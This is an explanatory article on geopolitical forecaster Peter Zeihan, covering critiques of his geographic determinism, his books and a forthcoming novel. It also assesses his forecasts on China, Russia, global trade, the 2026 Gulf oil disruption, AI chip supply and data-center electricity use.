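Critics often accuse Zeihan of determinism, the belief that conditions such as geography leave people little real choice. Angry Bear's *Book Review* (2025), reposted from an economist's blog, says he takes "geography-demography determinism" too seriously and compares him with Jared Diamond, who traced the wealth of societies to their environments. The economist admits to not finishing the book.

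Galjak makes the more careful case and calls Zeihan's outlook largely fatalistic. Zeihan writes that "Geography does not change, demographics do not lie". Galjak agrees that demographers can project populations, because only a few things affect the total, but argues that alliances and wars have far too many causes to be forecast the same way. Galjak also objects to Zeihan's insistence that he is describing what will happen, and cites recent advances in AI as a change Zeihan could not have foreseen.

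Zeihan describes *The Accidental Superpower* as a book of predictions, not recommendations. This helps defend him against the suspicion that he forecasts what he wants, but not against the charge of determinism. His treatment of individual countries is a better defense against that charge. On the William Blair podcast, he blamed Argentina's long decline purely on politics. He also said that Japan, which he had expected to go its own way, had surprised him by making deals with both Trump and Biden. He concedes that he does not know which path China or Germany will take as they decline. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer wonders whether this sets "a low bar", since several outcomes would count as success.

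Zeihan therefore gives political choice a role when he explains why a well-placed country has done badly or how a government has surprised him. He gives it a much smaller role when he writes about China and Russia, so the criticism best fits his verdicts on those two countries.

### What each book adds

Twelve, a Hachette imprint, published *The Accidental Superpower* on November 4, 2014. In it, Zeihan sets out the theory of geography and age structure, then forecasts how countries will fare over the following fifteen years. He predicts that Syria, Greece and Libya will fail as states, Russia and China will break into looser regions, and Brazil, India and Canada will decline. He expects France and Britain to cope, and Australia, Turkey and Argentina to be among those that prosper alongside the United States. He assessed some of these forecasts in a 2023 edition.

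Kirkus Reviews gave *The Accidental Superpower* a starred review and called it an "ingenious, optimistic overview" of American power. Zakaria called it "fascinating" in a *Washington Post* column that the speakers' bureau BigSpeak (2014) reposted. Publishers Weekly found the book stimulating but oversimplified.

Zeihan published *The Absent Superpower* through his own company in January 2017. It concentrates on shale, rock from which American companies had learned to extract oil and gas cheaply, and explains the drilling technology at length. Energy was one of several reasons the earlier book gave for the United States to lose interest in the world, and it is the main reason in this one. Zeihan expects three wars, in Europe, the Persian Gulf and East Asia, to disrupt oil supplies, and he expects the United States to stay out of them. Publishers Weekly called the book "impressive and sometimes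 irreverent".

*Disunited Nations*, published by Harper Business on March 3, 2020, is about which countries will replace the United States as regional leaders. Zeihan picks France over Germany, and Japan over China, and expects Turkey and Argentina to gain as well. He also considers Saudi Arabia a greater danger to the Middle East than Iran. In his first book, he had expected France only to cope. He had placed India among the declining countries in 2014, but by his 2022 podcast interview he counted it among the likely winners.

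Zeihan changed his mind about the United States too. According to Kirkus Reviews (2020), he had thought in 2014 that 2020 "would look a lot like 1950", without the fear of nuclear war. He now blamed presidents since George H. W. Bush for failing to decide what American power was for. Kirkus called *Disunited Nations* "masterful" and "relentlessly entertaining", while Publishers Weekly found some of its forecasts more convincing than others.

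*The End of the World Is Just the Beginning*, which Harper Business published on June 14, 2022, is the longest and best known of the four. Zeihan organizes it by industry instead of by country, with sections on transport, finance, energy, materials, manufacturing and food. In the energy section he argues that wind and solar power make sense on less than a fifth of the land in the populated continents, and that most of this land is far from large cities. In the food section he warns of mass famine. He told William Blair that new farming technology might save a billion people from starvation, but more than a billion others would still face famine or extreme malnutrition.

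*The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* entered the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list at number 12 and reached number 10 in July. Zeihan's company, Zeihan on Geopolitics, lists more than ten translations in *The End of the World Is Coming to Spain, France, Japan*. There are no reliable public sales figures for any of the four books.

Kling recommended the book to economics students as a thought experiment because it shows how much ordinary life depends on specialization and trade. He hoped it would turn out to be nothing more than that. Smith expected most of its forecasts to fail but thought it worth reading as a warning. Kirkus was less enthusiastic than before, finding it entertaining but too pessimistic.

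### *Acceptable Range*

Zeihan's next book, *Acceptable Range*, is a novel due on January 26, 2027, in hardcover and as an e-book. Zeihan on Geopolitics' *Peter's books* lists no new nonfiction after 2022 apart from the reissue of *The Accidental Superpower*. BenBella Books, the publisher, describes the novel as a near-future thriller about the collapse of advanced technology. A dying technology billionaire gives a woman named Zoe Wolfe a device she does not understand, and his killers pursue her from Lake Geneva to the copper mines of the Atacama Desert and the mountains of Central Asia. Meanwhile, someone is dismantling the infrastructure that modern life depends on.

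The novel's subject is close to that of the 2022 book. In his nonfiction, Zeihan expects supply chains to break down because the United States stops protecting them and populations age, while in the novel a conspiracy contributes to the breakdown. Zeihan on Geopolitics' *Acceptable Range* describes the novel as his first work of fiction and the start of a trilogy.

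## How have his forecasts held up, including those about AI?

Zeihan has been better at identifying which countries would come under pressure than at predicting when, or how badly. In 2010 he worked on a Stratfor forecast that Russia would try to regain lost territory within the decade, which it did. Events so far contradict three of his other forecasts: that China's economy would collapse in the same decade, that global trade would be close to its end in 2022, and that the right chips for AI would not be available until about 2040.

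### China and the 2010 forecast

Zeihan contributed to Stratfor's collective forecast for 2010 to 2020, which Stratfor dates to January 21, 2010. *Stratfor's Top Predictions for the Next Decade*, a summary that circulated in 2010, quotes the forecast as saying that China would "reduce its rate of growth dramatically". Zeihan's own wording was stronger: "we expect the economic collapse of China in this coming decade".

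The milder version of the forecast partly came true. By World Bank figures, China's growth slowed from 10.6 percent in 2010 to about 6 percent in 2019. But its output nearly doubled over the decade, even with the pandemic year included. Three years after Zeihan left, Stratfor (2015) conceded that it had "predicted China's weakness too early".

The summary also credits Zeihan with the remark that India "is the country of the future and always will be". India's economy rose from ninth-largest in the world in 2010 to fifth-largest in 2019.

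Zeihan still forecasts China's collapse, but he has moved the date. In 2022 he said it would happen by the end of the decade. In a July 2026 video about a 6 percent fall in marriage registrations, he said the only question was timing, "whether it's in single or double digits of years", which allows for a collapse in the 2040s.

In the same video he said that researchers in Shanghai were debating how many people under 40 China had overcounted, and that 500 million was one possibility. China officially has about 650 to 700 million people under 40, so subtracting 500 million would leave fewer than 200 million. Its education ministry counts more than 280 million students. Zeihan would probably distrust that figure too, but he cited no document for the 500 million.

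In October 2023, the YouTube channel Money & Macro examined his case for China's collapse in *Economist Fact-Checks Zeihan's China Collapse Story*. The video accepts that aging, debt and imported energy are real problems for China, but argues that Zeihan overstates many of them or uses evidence selectively, and that the Chinese government has adopted policies to limit the damage. Zeihan does not appear to have responded directly.

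His general defense is that Chinese statistics are unreliable, because local officials report whatever meets their quotas and statisticians fear punishment for bad news. He has a point, since the research firm Rhodium Group estimated China's growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent, about half the official 5 percent. But even by that estimate, the economy was growing. Other countries' customs offices also count Chinese goods as they arrive, and China's trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025.

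### Russia and Ukraine

The 2010 forecast was much more accurate about Russia. Stratfor expected Russia to spend the decade drawing the former Soviet republics back together and "above all reabsorb some territorial buffers". Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed a war in eastern Ukraine. Russia's 2008 war with Georgia was evidence for Stratfor's view, but many Western governments still expected better relations in 2010. Stratfor also thought Russia would seem "more aggressive and dangerous than it is in the long run", which looks wrong after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

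Two of the three wars that Zeihan forecast in *The Absent Superpower* have broken out, in Europe and the Persian Gulf. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came five years after the book. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Fortune (2026) reported more than two months later that the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet to the ocean, was still largely closed. Zeihan had expected the United States to stay out of these wars, but it armed Ukraine and helped start the one in the Gulf. This error damages his larger argument, which depends on American withdrawal.

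Zeihan assessed some of his own work in *The Accidental Superpower: Ten Years On* (2023). He admits that he overrated Russia's army, which failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and underrated the pull of Canadian identity in Alberta, an oil-producing province that he had thought would do better as part of the United States. In both cases he had paid too little attention to things that maps and population tables don't show, such as how well an army is run and which country people feel they belong to.

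In 2014 he forecast that Syria, Libya and Greece would fail as states within about fifteen years, and the results have been mixed. Libya has had rival governments for most of the period and the Syrian state broke apart, though both countries were already in turmoil when he wrote. Greece recovered, and in 2023 it regained the investment-grade credit rating it had lost in its debt crisis.

### Is global trade in its "final hours"?

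In 2022 Zeihan said global trade was in its "final hours". He set no date, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with years of growth. The volume of goods traded fell by about 1 percent in 2023 and grew by nearly 3 percent in 2024, according to the World Trade Organization. The UN's trade agency valued trade in goods and services at a record $33 trillion in 2024 and expected more than $35 trillion for 2025, though neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

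Zeihan deserves credit for expecting the United States to turn against free trade. In 2025 it raised its average tariff to the highest level since the 1930s, but world trade still grew.

A forecast from the turn of 2025 is easier to check because Zeihan tied it to a particular event. Twelve northern European countries had just agreed to ask ships leaving Russia's Baltic ports for proof of insurance. In *One Ship Inspection Could Unravel Global Maritime Shipping*, Zeihan said that if they began confiscating ships, "it is the end of the globalized system as we know it", since any country could then take any ship it liked. He added that he was not calling this the trigger. That April, Estonia detained a tanker for sailing without a valid flag and released it about two weeks later. France and the United States have since seized tankers. Other countries have not begun taking passing cargo at will.

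The Iran war has been a much harder test of Zeihan's forecasts. Between March and September 2026, world oil output averaged 8 million barrels a day below the previous year's level, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Zeihan expects danger at sea to cut off trade, but many shipowners took the risk. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) describes "dark crossings" of the strait, in which tankers switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack. By October, although attacks continued, the Gulf's crude exports were back to 82 percent of their pre-war level, while its refined fuel exports were still only at about half. The war has done real and lasting damage to trade but has come nowhere near ending it.

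### The June 2026 oil warning

On June 12, 2026, Zeihan made one of his most precise forecasts, saying that "in June or early July" oil stocks in at least half the world would fall to minimum operating levels, the amount that pipelines and refineries need to keep running. He thought this would probably happen whatever came of the talks between Washington and Tehran. He said prices would then "go through the roof".

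He reasoned that the war had stopped 10 to 13 million barrels a day of Gulf production and that the world was taking the same amount out of storage. In its June *Oil Market Report* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialized countries on energy, put the fall in stocks much lower, at 4.6 million barrels a day in May and an average of 3.8 million since the war began. Much of the difference came from people using less oil. Zeihan said demand "really hasn't dropped all that much", but the agency's July report shows that demand in May was 5.3 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier.

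The talks also led to an interim ceasefire in mid-June that let trapped tankers leave, and Gulf exports rose by 6.5 million barrels a day that month. Zeihan had said that new crude would take months to flow after a reopening, but the IEA recorded that Gulf production rose by 3.5 million barrels a day in June alone. Total stocks grew by 21 million barrels. By early July, North Sea crude cost about $68 a barrel, $2 less than before the war.

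The danger he described was still real. The June increase in stocks was all in oil aboard ships, while stocks on land fell by 96 million barrels. Fighting resumed on July 7 and 8, and the price spiked to $105 on July 23, according to the IEA's August report. Crude peaked at $136 on October 8 before falling to about $93, according to Financial News' *IEA says oil supply overtakes demand as North Sea Dated falls 32%* (2026). In November, stocks on land were at their lowest since at least 2016.

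A client who bought crude at about $82 a barrel in mid-June because of this video would have been down 17 percent by Zeihan's deadline and up 66 percent by October 8. Zeihan was right that the market was fragile, but the timing depended on the negotiations, which he had told viewers to disregard.

Professional oil traders made similar mistakes. The head of analysis at Gunvor, a large trading company, said in late April that another month of closure would effectively exhaust the world's stockpiles, Fortune reported. In July, Zeihan attributed the delay to a Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea, which carries about 7 million barrels a day and which he said had made up roughly a third of the lost supply.

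### Did AI have to wait for better chips?

Zeihan discussed AI at length in January 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Ready for Mass Application*. He thought the technology was promising but argued that hardware would hold it back. AI companies rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games, run hot, and use a lot of electricity. He expected a prototype of a purpose-built AI chip by the end of 2025, enough chips for a single server farm by the end of 2027, and mass production in 2029 or 2030.

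That was his best case. More than 9,000 companies supply the advanced chip industry, and Zeihan said that about half the steps depend on small firms with no competitors. He thought some of those suppliers would probably fail as globalization broke down, and that rebuilding would take 10 to 15 years, until "about 2040". Until then, he said, the next president would have to choose between crop genetics, worker productivity, finance and defense, because there would be enough chips for only one of them.

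The first step was already out of date. Google had been running its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, since 2015. Zeihan said a proper AI chip would be bigger than a dinner plate, and the American company Cerebras had unveiled one of about that size in 2019. Nvidia had also adapted its data center GPUs well beyond gaming, adding circuits designed for the calculations that language models use.

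Supply did not stall either. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but far from a shortage that leaves room for only one use in four.

Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that, in the third quarter, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses were using it. Most employees still don't use AI every day, but banks, armies, crop scientists and office workers are all using it at the same time, and no president has had to choose among them.

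In autumn 2026, Zeihan said that GPUs with cooling built into the chip would not arrive before 2030. AI spread without these GPUs, which were a useful improvement but not the requirement he had taken them for.

Parts of the argument have held up better. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and a war there would cut supply badly, though how long a recovery would take is untested. He also expected data centers' electricity use to double within a few years, and in 2025 the IEA forecast that it would slightly more than double between 2024 and 2030.

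His later forecasts for the industry have started poorly. In *The Death of the US Tech Sector*, a two-part series from late 2025, he argued that retiring baby boomers were making capital scarce and that the millennials who had built the industry were getting too old for it. He expected fewer and slower breakthroughs. On January 15, 2026, in *The Semiconductor Tariff Nightmare*, he said that a new American tariff would "freeze the use of semiconductors at the high end", because importers had to declare what each chip was for. Epoch AI's data, which run to the middle of 2026, show no freeze and suggest that the industry was still finding capital. The data are global, but American companies are the largest buyers. Axios reported in November that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. Zeihan has long expected the United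 States to outperform, but this part of its growth came from an industry he had expected to decline.

His claims about China's chips have held up better. In a 2026 video he estimated that Chinese-made AI chips do a third as many computations as the best foreign ones and use up to three times the power, so China would need nine data centers to match one in America. The exact ratio is debatable, but export controls have clearly held Chinese chipmakers back. He also pointed out that the United States could not make the best chips alone, since it depends on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese factories. Even so, Chinese companies have released models only some months behind the best American ones, so the gap in AI is smaller than the gap in chips.

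### Data centers and electricity

In *Data Centers: A Necessary Evil…Kinda* (2026), Zeihan argues that the country cannot do without data centers, even though they are loud and use a great deal of power and water. Besides AI, he says, they support bank accounts, email, mobile calls, weather and climate models, and the systems that reorder food for grocery stores. Without them, he says, some 10 million Americans would be doing paperwork that computers now handle. That number is a guess, but these services do depend on data centers, and people debating AI often overlook this.

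He is also right that data centers strain the power supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Zeihan gives a higher figure, saying the AI data centers now planned would require a grid about 25 percent larger, but he is counting every project developers say they want, and many will never be built. He cautiously supports Donald Trump's proposal that large data centers generate their own power and sell the surplus, but notes that it would need an act of Congress.

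Some of his details are wrong. He says that over half of a data center's electricity goes on cooling, which is easy to check with a standard measure called power usage effectiveness:

PUE = total power ÷ power used by computing equipment

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computers use, so a perfect score is 1. If cooling took more than half the power, as Zeihan claimed, the PUE would be above 2. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators every year, reported an average of 1.54 in 2025. At that level, computing takes about 65 percent of the power, and cooling shares the other 35 percent with lighting and electrical losses. Google reported a PUE of 1.09 for its own sites in 2024, which leaves about 8 percent for everything except computing. Zeihan's claim would have been plausible in 2007, when Uptime's average was 2.5.

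He also says no data center anywhere runs on solar or wind power "at all". Very few could run on them alone, because the computers need power day and night. But the IEA estimated in 2025 that renewable sources, mostly wind, solar and hydropower, supplied about 27 percent of data centers' electricity.

His dismissal of data centers in space has a similar flaw. Heat escapes slowly in a vacuum, so an orbiting data center would need large radiators, and Zeihan puts the area for a one-gigawatt site at tens or even hundreds of square kilometers. But a panel at 60°C that radiates from both sides sheds roughly 1,250 watts per square meter, so the site would need a little under one square kilometer. Launching, shielding and repairing the equipment would still be enormously expensive, so he may well be right that the idea makes no sense.

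Zeihan has no known position on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, or on the risk of people losing control of them. Neither subject comes up in these videos. He comes closest in a 2026 video on cyberattacks, where he mentions Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and says it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. That question is about how people use AI, not whether AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. In January 2025 he did call the long wait for better chips "a borderline good thing" because he thought it would give Americans another 15 years to work out how to handle the technology, but they have had much less time than that.
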